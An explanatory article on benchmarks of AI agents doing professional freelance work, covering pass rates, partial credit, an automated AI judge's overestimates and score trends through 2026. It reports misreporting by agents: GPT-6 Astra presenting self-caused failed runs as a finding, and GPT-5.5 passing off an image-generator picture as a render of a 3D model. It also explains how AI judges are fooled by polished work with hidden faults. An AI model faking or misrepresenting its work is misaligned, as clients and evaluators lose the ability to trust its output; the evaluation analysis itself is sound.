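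This means that their work met 65% of the rubric on average, not that they finished 65% of the tasks or saved 65% of the time. Epoch AI could safely hand over a task only if the work scored 100%. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch AI would have rejected every one of these deliverables or sent it back for revision, so the same work would have scored zero under a pass-or-fail rule.

Some rubric items were easier than others, as the models could suggest promising research topics but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Under a rubric, this work could still earn points for running the experiment and writing it up, even though the main conclusion was wrong.

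Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Leaving the task out makes sense in a test of what AI can't yet do, but the remaining tasks then understate how much of the staff's work AI can take over. RLI has a similar gap because it left out content writing.

Hong (2026) tested six newer models in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and still none met the employee standard.

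### Pass rates and partial credit for the same work

RLI and Epoch AI's test use different tasks, so comparing their scores can't show how much partial credit changes a result. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports scores with and without partial credit for the same runs. Its tasks, like most of RLI's, come from projects that professionals had already completed. But programs do most of the scoring, by comparing the agent's files with an expert's version.

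The table shows four results from the 67 tasks in the easiest of the test's three levels. The pass rate is the share of tasks with full marks, and the mean score includes partial credit. Codex is OpenAI's scaffold, Claude Code is Anthropic's, and the researchers built ALE-Claw.

| Scaffold and model (2026) | Pass rate | Mean score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 38.1% | 64.7 |
| Claude Code, Fable 5 | 34.3% | 63.4 |
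| ALE-Claw, GPT-5.5 | 32.8% | 67.4 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 26.9% | 60.2 |

Fable 5 passed 34.3% of tasks, which contributed 34.3 points to its mean score of 63.4. The other 29.1 points came from the tasks it failed, on which it averaged about 44 out of 100. On the hardest level, it passed no tasks and had a mean score of 5.2.

The choice of score can also change which agent looks best. Codex has the highest pass rate in the table, but ALE-Claw has the highest mean score. The difference in means is small enough that chance could explain it. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026), which studies agents that continue another agent's unfinished work, reports a clearer case. Giving the Kimi model a structured description of the work so far led it to complete 67 more tasks in full, while its mean score fell by 3.33 points.

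A model can have a high mean score and still fail many tasks. In the same study, GPT-5.4 had a mean score of 92.76 but met every requirement on only 52.1% of the tasks.

A scoring rule can give partial credit and still be strict about serious faults. Most tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* have a basic condition that the work must meet to earn any points. For example, an agent's instructions for a cutting machine score zero if they would make the tool crash into something, however accurate the rest of the part would have been. RLI's evaluators did much the same when they stopped at a critical flaw.

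Scores on *Agents' Last Exam* can be confusing when a source doesn't specify whether they are pass rates or mean scores. In September 2026, OpenAI listed Fable 5 at 48.7% and its own GPT-6 Astra at 59.3%. Sun and colleagues give Fable 5 an overall pass rate of 22.0%, and their results for the three levels imply a mean score of about 40. OpenAI's figures are therefore more likely to be mean scores than pass rates, though OpenAI may also have used different tasks or settings.

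Fable 5's pass rate of 22.0% on *Agents' Last Exam* is fairly close to its 15.8% on RLI in July 2026. But GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Fable 5 on *Agents' Last Exam*, with 24.0%, and much worse on RLI, with 6.3%. Although both tests require complete success, they don't measure quite the same ability, probably in part because *Agents' Last Exam* favors results that a program can check, while many RLI projects also depend on taste.

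### Choosing a rule

A pass rate is the right measure for someone who wants to hand over a job and use the result unchanged. *APEX-Agents* (2026), another test of professional tasks, ranks agents by the share of tasks on which they meet every criterion, because all its criteria are essential. It also reports the average share of criteria met, which it describes as more useful for training because a model can learn from partial progress. When work is hard to divide into criteria, developers can use Elo for a similar purpose, to tell whether a new agent is better than the last one even if both nearly always fail.

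GDPval's rule is good for finding out how AI work compares with an expert's when the two are close. Patwardhan and colleagues also used the results to estimate whether AI saves time for someone who tries it once and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough:

Expected time = AI's time + checking time + (1 − success rate) × human's time

An expert took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to check the AI's version. Using GPT-5, which succeeded 39.0% of the time, made the expert about 1.12 times as fast. With the older GPT-4o, which succeeded 12.5% of the time, the expert would have been faster working alone.

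By the same formula, if the AI's own time is negligible, trying it saves time on average only when checking its work takes less than the success rate multiplied by the human's time. At RLI's pass rates, the limit on checking time for a project of the median length, 11.5 hours, was about 17 minutes with Manus in October 2025 and about 1 hour 50 minutes with Fable 5 in July 2026. Both figures assume that the agent is as likely to pass this project as any other and that the client discards all failed work.

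Many clients would keep a nearly finished animation and pay someone to fix it. Their savings would depend on how long the repairs take. They can't estimate that from a mean score, because one missing requirement might take five minutes to add or require starting again.

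## Whether an AI could replace the human evaluators

Mazeika and colleagues used only human evaluators because they thought no automated system available in 2025 could do the job. An evaluator had to open many kinds of files, interact with their contents, and compare images, sound and 3D models with the professional's versions. The agents being tested were failing at much the same computer work, so an AI judge would probably miss many of the faults they had missed.

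### What a judge has to inspect

An AI judge needs to be able to examine everything that evaluators can open in the viewer that Mazeika and colleagues built, including databases and decks of flashcards. Converting everything to text and still images would be simplest, but it would lose much of what a client notices. For the tree-care advertisement, the client supplied a recorded voice-over and wanted about a minute of animation to match it. Still frames can show whether the drawings look professional, but not whether the safety scene appears when the narrator starts talking about safety.

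The researchers report no trial of an automated judge in 2025, so their view was plausible but untested. It also committed them to slow human judging. Scale AI's leaderboard lists 15 agents and agent versions after the July 2026 update. At about 137 hours each, judging them all takes more than 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one person.

Elo scores take additional time. Evaluators needed an average of 17.4 minutes to compare two AI deliverables, because they had more files to inspect. Adding one agent to the seven entries in the original ranking would take about 100 hours of evaluator time, with 25 comparisons against each entry and two evaluators per comparison.

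An automated judge would make it easier to test new agents often, but would remove only part of the expense. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety capped spending at $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. A full set of deliverables could therefore cost up to $12,000, or $36,000 for Fable 5, before anyone judged it.

### The July 2026 experiment

The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and described the results in the same July announcement. The judge, a leading AI model working as an agent, opened the AI's deliverable and the professional's in real applications, inspected them as a client would, and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The announcement doesn't name the model or give the time it spent on each project.

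The judge also needed a threshold for how favorable its assessment had to be to count as a pass. The Center set a single threshold for all kinds of projects, using four agents whose work people had already judged: Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human evaluators had passed 3.3% of that work, so the researchers adjusted the threshold until the AI judge passed about the same share. The agents' separate scores on Scale AI's leaderboard imply that this 3.3% was 32 passes out of 960.

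The researchers then kept the threshold fixed and ran the judge on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which they had not used for tuning. The table gives the percentages and the numbers of projects consistent with them.

| Agent | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier agents together | 3.3% (32 of 960) | About 3% | None, because of the tuning |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 of 240) | 17.9% (43 of 240) | 2.9 times |
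| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 of 240) | 18.8% (45 of 240) | 2.3 times |

Other reasonable thresholds gave similar results, with overestimates of roughly 3 times for GPT-5.5 and 2.5 times for Opus 4.8. The Center published no result from the judge for Fable 5, the best agent in the same announcement, and didn't explain why.

The researchers chose the threshold so that the judge's pass rate would closely match the human rate on the four earlier agents, so the match is not evidence that the judge was accurate. The judge could have passed 32 deliverables, none of which people had passed, and still matched the rate.

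The AI judge often passed work from the newer agents that people rejected. Even if it passed all 15 of the GPT-5.5 deliverables that people accepted, it must also have passed at least 28 that they rejected. This means people rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 deliverables it passed, and at least 56% of the Opus 4.8 deliverables it passed.

An increase in good work from the newer agents can't explain this on its own. On the four earlier agents, the judge passed at most about 3.4% of the deliverables that human evaluators had failed, and that assumes every one of its passes was wrong. The rate was at least 12% on GPT-5.5 and at least 11% on Opus 4.8, more than three times as high.

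These calculations treat the human verdicts as correct, as the researchers did. If the evaluators wrongly failed some good work, the judge would look less accurate than it was. The 2025 audit put the share of such mistakes at no more than 5.8%, though it covered much weaker work. At that rate, GPT-5.5 would gain about 13 passes, raising its total from 15 to about 28, still far below 43. An expert review of the disputed deliverables would be better evidence, but the Center doesn't report one.

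### Why the threshold stopped working

Weak work usually looks weak. A judge can tell without close inspection that a client who ordered an eight-minute video would reject an eight-second one. Better agents produce more work that looks finished but has a serious hidden fault, and a threshold tuned on the older work has hardly been tested on such cases.

Suppose an AI judge can assess only how professional a deliverable looks. Out of 100 deliverables from an older agent, 4 look professional and 3 of those are acceptable. A threshold that passes those 4 gives nearly the right acceptance rate. Out of 100 deliverables from a newer agent, 20 look professional, but only 7 are acceptable. The same threshold now passes 20, almost three times as many as it should, although the judge hasn't changed. These numbers are invented, but they produce an error about as large as the one for GPT-5.5.

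The newer agents' setup may have made the problem worse. An AI critic had already inspected their deliverables and requested changes, so the remaining faults were likely ones that an AI inspection misses. The earlier agents probably had no critic, since the Center describes it as an addition to the setup. Running the judge on work GPT-5.5 produced without a critic would show how much the critic contributed to the problem.

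### The faked bathroom render

The bathroom picture that GPT-5.5 made with an image generator for the apartment project had a hidden fault of this kind. Designers normally build a 3D model and have software calculate the picture from it, which is called rendering. Everything in a rendered picture has a definite size and position in the model.

GPT-5.5's actual 3D model was a misshapen arrangement of blocks with no surface materials. A client who approved the picture would have had no usable model to revise and could not have been sure that the bathtub in the picture would fit in the room.

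A judge that looks only at the picture has little reason to reject it. To discover the fake, the judge has to open the 3D file, view the model from a suitable angle and notice that it doesn't match the picture. The Center for AI Safety argues that an AI judge won't do this if it can't reliably operate the software, and that operating such software is among the weakest skills of current agents.

This convincingly explains how an AI judge could be fooled, but the Center doesn't say whether its own judge passed this deliverable or how many of the extra passes involved hidden faults. Some of the judge's mistakes could have had other causes, such as a poor sense of what a client considers professional. In the ring project, for example, a judge could see the simple rounded prongs and still not recognize them as a sign of low effort.

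The human evaluators may also have had easier tools. The 2025 study's viewer displays 3D models in a web browser, while the AI judge had to operate real applications. Giving the judge pictures of each model from several angles would test whether the software was the main obstacle. If the judge still accepted the fake bathroom, better tools alone would not be enough.

### Why a good ranking doesn't give a correct score

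The judge was better at putting the agents in order. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human one, where 1 means that the orders are identical and 0 means that they are unrelated. When there are no ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of agents and *d* is the difference between an agent's places in the two rankings. The scores don't appear in the formula. If human evaluators passed 2%, 5% and 8% of three agents' work and an AI judge passed 6%, 15% and 24%, the correlation would be 1, even though the AI's scores were three times as high.

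The Center doesn't state how many agents it ranked. If it ranked five, a correlation of 0.90 would mean that one pair of neighboring agents had swapped places, and a random order would do at least that well about 4% of the time. Part of the ranking was also fairly easy, because people had passed clearly more work by the two newer agents than by the older ones. The four agents used for tuning had between 6 and 10 passes each, so the human ranking of those four could itself be partly luck.

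The result supports the Center's suggestion that an automated judge could track relative progress, at least between one generation of agents and the next. It is weaker evidence that the judge can rank agents that perform similarly. The judge put Opus 4.8 ahead of GPT-5.5, as the human evaluators did, but by two projects instead of five.

Dividing the judge's scores by a fixed number wouldn't reliably correct them either. The judge gave roughly the right pass rate for the older agents, by design, but overestimated the newer two by different amounts. If it passed 40% of a future agent's work, the correction for GPT-5.5 would give about 14% and the one for Opus 4.8 about 18%. People would have to evaluate at least a sample of the new work to find out whether either figure was close.

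### GDPval's automated grader

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI had also tried to automate the slow expert grading of GDPval by training a model to compare deliverables as the experts did. The model agreed with the experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

The gap may be larger than it looks, because much of the agreement could be chance. Assuming 55% agreement by chance, as before, the grader's corrected agreement with an expert is 0.24, about a third lower than the 0.36 between experts. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts and do not consider the grader a full substitute. Because of the grader's limitations, they don't provide automated results for all of the 220 public tasks.

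*Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, an unsigned online note about GDPval, adds that the grader, which was based on GPT-5, agreed with experts most often on work by weaker models and less often on work by capable OpenAI models. This account is secondhand, but it describes a weakness similar to that in the RLI experiment, where the judge failed on newer and better work.

An agreement rate also doesn't show whether a judge's mistakes favor one side. On GPT-5.5's RLI projects, the AI judge may have agreed with people on as many as 212 of 240 verdicts, or 88%, compared with 66% for the GDPval grader. The judge still nearly tripled the agent's score, because in that case all 28 disagreements would have been undeserved passes. If they had been split evenly between undeserved passes and undeserved fails, the agreement rate would have been the same and the score would have been correct.

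### Using an AI judge to save human time

An overly generous judge might still be useful as a filter. If people checked only the deliverables it passed, they would evaluate 43 of GPT-5.5's 240, which would take about 25 hours instead of 137. The final score would stay the same if the judge passed all 15 deliverables that people accepted. If it rejected five of them, the score would fall from 6.25% to about 4.2%. The Center for AI Safety hasn't published how many of the 15 its judge passed, so outsiders can't tell how well this would work.

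Neither the Center nor Scale AI seems to have announced another automated judge for RLI by early December 2026. New scores have continued to appear, sometimes without an account of who judged the work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from November 2026, gives that model an RLI score of 41.3% but leaves the methods to a separate document. Human evaluators probably judged the model's work, since the projects are private and Scale Labs runs the evaluations by hand. If an AI judge like the one from July had produced the score, the score from human evaluators could be less than half as high.

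## Scores under the same standard through November 2026

Claude Fable 5.2's 41.3% is more than 16 times Manus's 2.5%, the top score in the first ranking. Almost all of the increase came in the second half of 2026. On Scale AI's leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 only equaled Manus, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored half as much. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 then reached 3.75%, and its Opus 4.6 reached 4.17%, which is ten projects to Manus's six, a difference that chance could easily explain.

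The table gives the later scores, with the number of passes that fits each percentage. The last column gives the Wilson interval, calculated the same way as the earlier one for Manus. It doesn't account for mistakes by the evaluators.

| Published | Agent | Automation rate | Projects passed | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | 1.2–5.3% |
| Before July 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | 2.3–7.5% |
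| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | 3.8–10.1% |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | 5.5–12.5% |
| July 2026 | Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | 11.8–21.0% |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 | 13.6–23.3% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | 16.2–26.4% |
| November 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | 16.5–26.9% |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | 35.2–47.6% |

Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 are too close together to rank. Fable 5.2 is clearly ahead of all three.

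### Two scores for Fable 5

Early reports put Fable 5 at 16.1%. The figure appears in *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, and in an article by The Decoder. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, it comes from a test that US export controls interrupted when Fable 5 had completed only 218 of the 240 projects. *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page by the software company Bike4Mind, dates the model's suspension to 12 June 2026. Anthropic later restored access.

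Fable 5 scored 16.1% on the first 218 of the 240 projects, so it must have passed 35. According to 新智元, the Center for AI Safety said that the 22 missing projects came from all fields and levels of difficulty, and that the score would still be 14.6% (35 ÷ 240) if Fable 5 failed all of them. By 23 July, Scale AI's leaderboard listed 15.8%, which fits 38 passes out of 240. Fable 5 therefore seems to have passed three of the last 22, about the same rate as before.

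### Where the November scores came from

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to the date on its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The four November scores come from a comparison table on Anthropic's product page for the model, where the company doesn't state who ran the tests or judged the work.

Scale AI was probably involved, since the Center for AI Safety directs developers who want a model evaluated to a contact there. The testers also seem to have had all 240 projects, including the private ones, because scores of 17.9% and 20.8% correspond to whole numbers of passes out of 240, but not out of the 230 private projects or the 10 public ones. None of this proves that Scale AI's evaluators gave the verdicts.

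Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at "high" effort, which sets how much the model reasons before it acts. Fable 5.2 has at least one higher setting, and the other three models ran at their highest, so extra effort doesn't explain Fable 5.2's lead. The table has no RLI score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and leaves out OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which Hong tested on Epoch AI's tasks that month. It therefore doesn't show how far Anthropic was ahead of its competitors' newest models.

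In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) called the RLI result a large and important gain and took it as proof that the model could handle tasks that were previously impossible. The totals don't quite prove that. Fable 5.2 passed 48 more projects than Opus 5.5, so it must have passed at least 48 that Opus 5.5 failed. But Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had 144 passes between them, and if they passed mostly different projects, together they may already have covered nearly all of those that Fable 5.2 passed. A list of passes by project would show whether they had. Fable 5.2's 99 passes probably include some projects that none of the three had passed, since stronger and weaker models tend to succeed on the same easy projects.

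### What changed besides the models

For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety also gave the agents a much better setup. It ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, the scaffolds that software developers use with those models every day. It added a tool to each scaffold for operating a desktop. The agent takes a screenshot, clicks or types, and takes another screenshot to see the result.

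The desktop had more than 30 professional programs, including Blender and FreeCAD for 3D work, Inkscape for graphics, Kdenlive for video and MuseScore for sheet music. Agents could also use an A100, a powerful Nvidia processor, for jobs such as rendering an animation. They had up to 24 hours for each project, compared with the one-hour default on the desktop in 2025.

The Center also raised the budget per project from $30 to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, which Anthropic charges more for. It chose these limits so that few projects would reach them. In late July, Scale AI's leaderboard still listed the $30 limit alongside scores from the new setup.

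The Center had noticed that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, so it also added a second agent to act as a demanding client. It considered this addition especially useful. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and checks them against the brief. The first agent then makes corrections, and the two repeat the process until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out. In 2025, the researchers had only told some agents to check their own work.

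The critic makes the 2026 scores harder to compare with the human work. A freelancer can get a client's opinion on a draft, and the agents now get an AI's imitation of that feedback. The system still works without human help, so the result is still full automation. But the scores now measure a team of agents with a large budget, and someone who gives the same brief to the same model in an ordinary chat window should expect a lower success rate.

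### How much of the rise came from better models

Nobody has published a run of a 2025 model under the 2026 conditions, or the reverse, so the two causes can't be separated exactly. Running Opus 4.5 on all 240 projects with the July setup would cost at most $12,000 and would also require about 137 hours of evaluators' time at the 2025 speed.

The July scores give some evidence that better conditions alone were not enough to produce a large rise. GPT-5.5 passed 15 projects with the new scaffold, the critic, the software and the extra time. Opus 4.6 had passed 10 in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product for office work, before the Center introduced the full July setup. The difference is only five projects, although it would understate the effect of the better conditions if GPT-5.5 was a much weaker model for this kind of work.

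Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are a closer comparison because they came from the same developer and ran in the same scaffold, and each had a critic. Fable 5 passed 38 projects and Opus 4.8 passed 20. Fable 5's larger budget mainly offset its higher price, so most of this difference probably came from the model.

The jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is the largest in the table, at 56 projects, and the hardest to interpret. Anthropic doesn't describe the setup for either test on its product page. It lowered the price of the newer model by 20%, so a fixed budget would buy 25% more work, but that seems far too little to more than double the score.

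Better vision is a plausible reason, since many of the 2025 failures came from agents that couldn't see what was wrong with their work. Between the two versions, Anthropic's scores rose from 44.8% to 73.4% on reading charts and from 27.6% to 64.9% on controlling a simulated robot from camera images. Anthropic also calls Fable 5.2 its best model for designing objects and mentions 3D worlds, animations and videos with sound, which are common in RLI. But reading images accurately is evidently not enough, since GPT-6 Astra scored 71.0% on the chart test and passed only half as many RLI projects.

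The effect of the working conditions also depends on the model. A 24-hour limit doesn't help an agent that mistakenly marks the work as finished after 20 minutes and stops. A critic helps only if it can find the faults and the first agent can fix them. The July setup might have added almost nothing to Manus's score in 2025 but a great deal to Fable 5's. If so, no fixed share of the rise can be attributed to the setup.

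### What the rise says about the near-zero scores

The published pass rule did not change. In July 2026, Scale AI's leaderboard still gave the three-point scale and the reasonable-client standard. An agent can pass 99 projects under that rule, so the rule alone can't have kept the 2025 scores near zero.

Some other doubts about the test also look weaker. At least 99 of the briefs must contain enough information for an AI to do the job. If the evaluators still know which work is the AI's, they are not so prejudiced that they reject all of it. The emphasis on animation, design and 3D models made the projects difficult for the agents of 2025, but not impossible for AI.

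The all-or-nothing rule still matters, because it affects how fast the score rises. In the invented project with ten independent requirements, the success rate on single requirements, *q*, that would produce a given score is:

*q* = (automation rate)^(1/10)

| Automation rate | Success on each requirement | Failures on each requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 69% | 31% |
| 15.8% | 83% | 17% |
| 41.3% | 92% | 8% |

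In this example, an agent that becomes a third better at meeting individual requirements goes from passing almost no projects to passing two in five. The real projects don't fit the example exactly, but the same effect would make agents look worse than they were in 2025 and make their progress look more sudden than it was.

Other scores on Anthropic's product page fit this pattern. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Fable 5.2 met 66.1% of the rubric and Fable 5.1 met 61.5%. That gap is 4.6 percentage points, while their RLI scores were more than 23 points apart. The two tests use different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

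### Whether the judging stayed equally strict

Evaluators can apply the same rule differently over time. By November, they may have needed more than the original 20 minutes for each project, as Mazeika and colleagues had expected, or they may have kept to the limit and missed more faults. Neither the Center's July announcement nor Anthropic's product page gives an agreement figure or mentions an audit of the passes.

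The Center's comments on Fable 5 suggest that the standard had not become more lenient by July. The Center showed three of the model's deliverables (the ring, the tree-care advertisement and the apartment design) and wrote that all were better than earlier attempts, but that a client would accept none of them as finished work. The ring failed because of the shape of its prongs. There are no similar examples for Fable 5.2, so readers can't see what kind of work now passes.

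The risk of evaluators passing flawed work is greater than before, because a polished apartment design could hide a wrong measurement in one of a dozen drawings. If one in ten of Fable 5.2's passes were wrong, its score would fall to about 37%. Almost half of its passes would have to be wrong for its score to fall to Opus 5.5's level. An error rate that high is unlikely unless the judging changed between the two tests.

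An audit would still be practical because one person could recheck all 99 passes in about 19 hours, at the 2025 average of 11.4 minutes each.

### Long projects were no harder than short ones

The Center for AI Safety also used the July results to find out whether agents do worse on projects that take people longer. On software tasks they usually do, which allows researchers to describe a model by its time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. A common way to calculate this is to fit a curve to the results:

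Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* log *t*))

Here *t* is the time a human needs, and *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit the data. The time horizon is the value of *t* at which the chance of success is 50%, which happens when log *t* = *a* ÷ *b*. The method only makes sense if *b* is clearly positive, meaning that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer.

When the Center grouped the RLI projects by how long the professional took to complete them, each model's pass rate was flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. The Center concluded that time horizons don't work for such varied projects.

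The finding covers all the projects together, and the pattern within each kind of work could be different. Suppose illustrations average 20 hours of human work and agents often pass them, while transcriptions average 3 hours and agents always fail them. Longer projects would then have a higher pass rate overall, even if agents did worse on a 40-hour illustration than on a 10-hour one. GPT-5.5 also had only 15 passes across all the groups, so a gentle fall in success on longer projects might not have been visible, though a steep one probably would have been.

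If the overall pattern is right, the first projects that an AI can take over won't necessarily be the small ones.

### What 41.3% means for jobs

A score of 41.3% means the agent produced acceptable work on about two in five of these projects. The score doesn't measure the share of freelancers AI could replace or the share of their income at risk, because the projects are not a representative sample of paid work and each starts after somebody has found the client, agreed on the job and written a complete brief. Anthropic also gives no figure for dollars earned, so the 99 acceptable projects could be worth much more or much less than 41.3% of the total value.

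The price of an attempt has become important too. Suppose a client tries the AI first and hires a freelancer if it fails. On average, this saves money only if:

Cost of an AI attempt < pass rate × freelancer's price

For a project at the mean price of $632.60, the limit was about $100 with Fable 5 and is about $260 with Fable 5.2. At the median price of $200, the limits are about $32 and $83. An attempt that used Fable 5's whole $150 budget would therefore not have been worth the money even on a project at the mean price. Most attempts cost less than $150, but the Center hasn't published the average cost.

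Clients who try an AI first also have to spend time checking whether its work is good. With Fable 5.2, the client of a median project could spend up to about 4 hours and 45 minutes checking before the attempt took more human time than it saved, compared with 1 hour and 50 minutes for Fable 5. A competent client would need far less time to check most projects of that size. On this measure, it now makes sense to give many RLI projects to an AI first, even though the AI usually fails.

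The human pass rate is still unknown. Fable 5.2's score would be just under half of the human rate if other freelancers passed 90% of the projects, and more than four-fifths of it if they passed 50%.

Success on single projects also doesn't carry over easily to a whole job, and Fable 5.2 still fell short of the employee standard in Hong's November tests. In October, Hong and colleagues had noted that AI's economic effects seemed to be growing more slowly than its test scores. They suggested that this was because many tests cover only work that is easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models for the test. The first reason applies less to RLI than to most tests, because people judge whole deliverables. The second is more of a concern because, although most of the projects are private, a developer can still train a model on similar animations, floor plans and product designs.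 The model would get better at real work of those kinds, but its RLI score would overstate its progress on other kinds of work.
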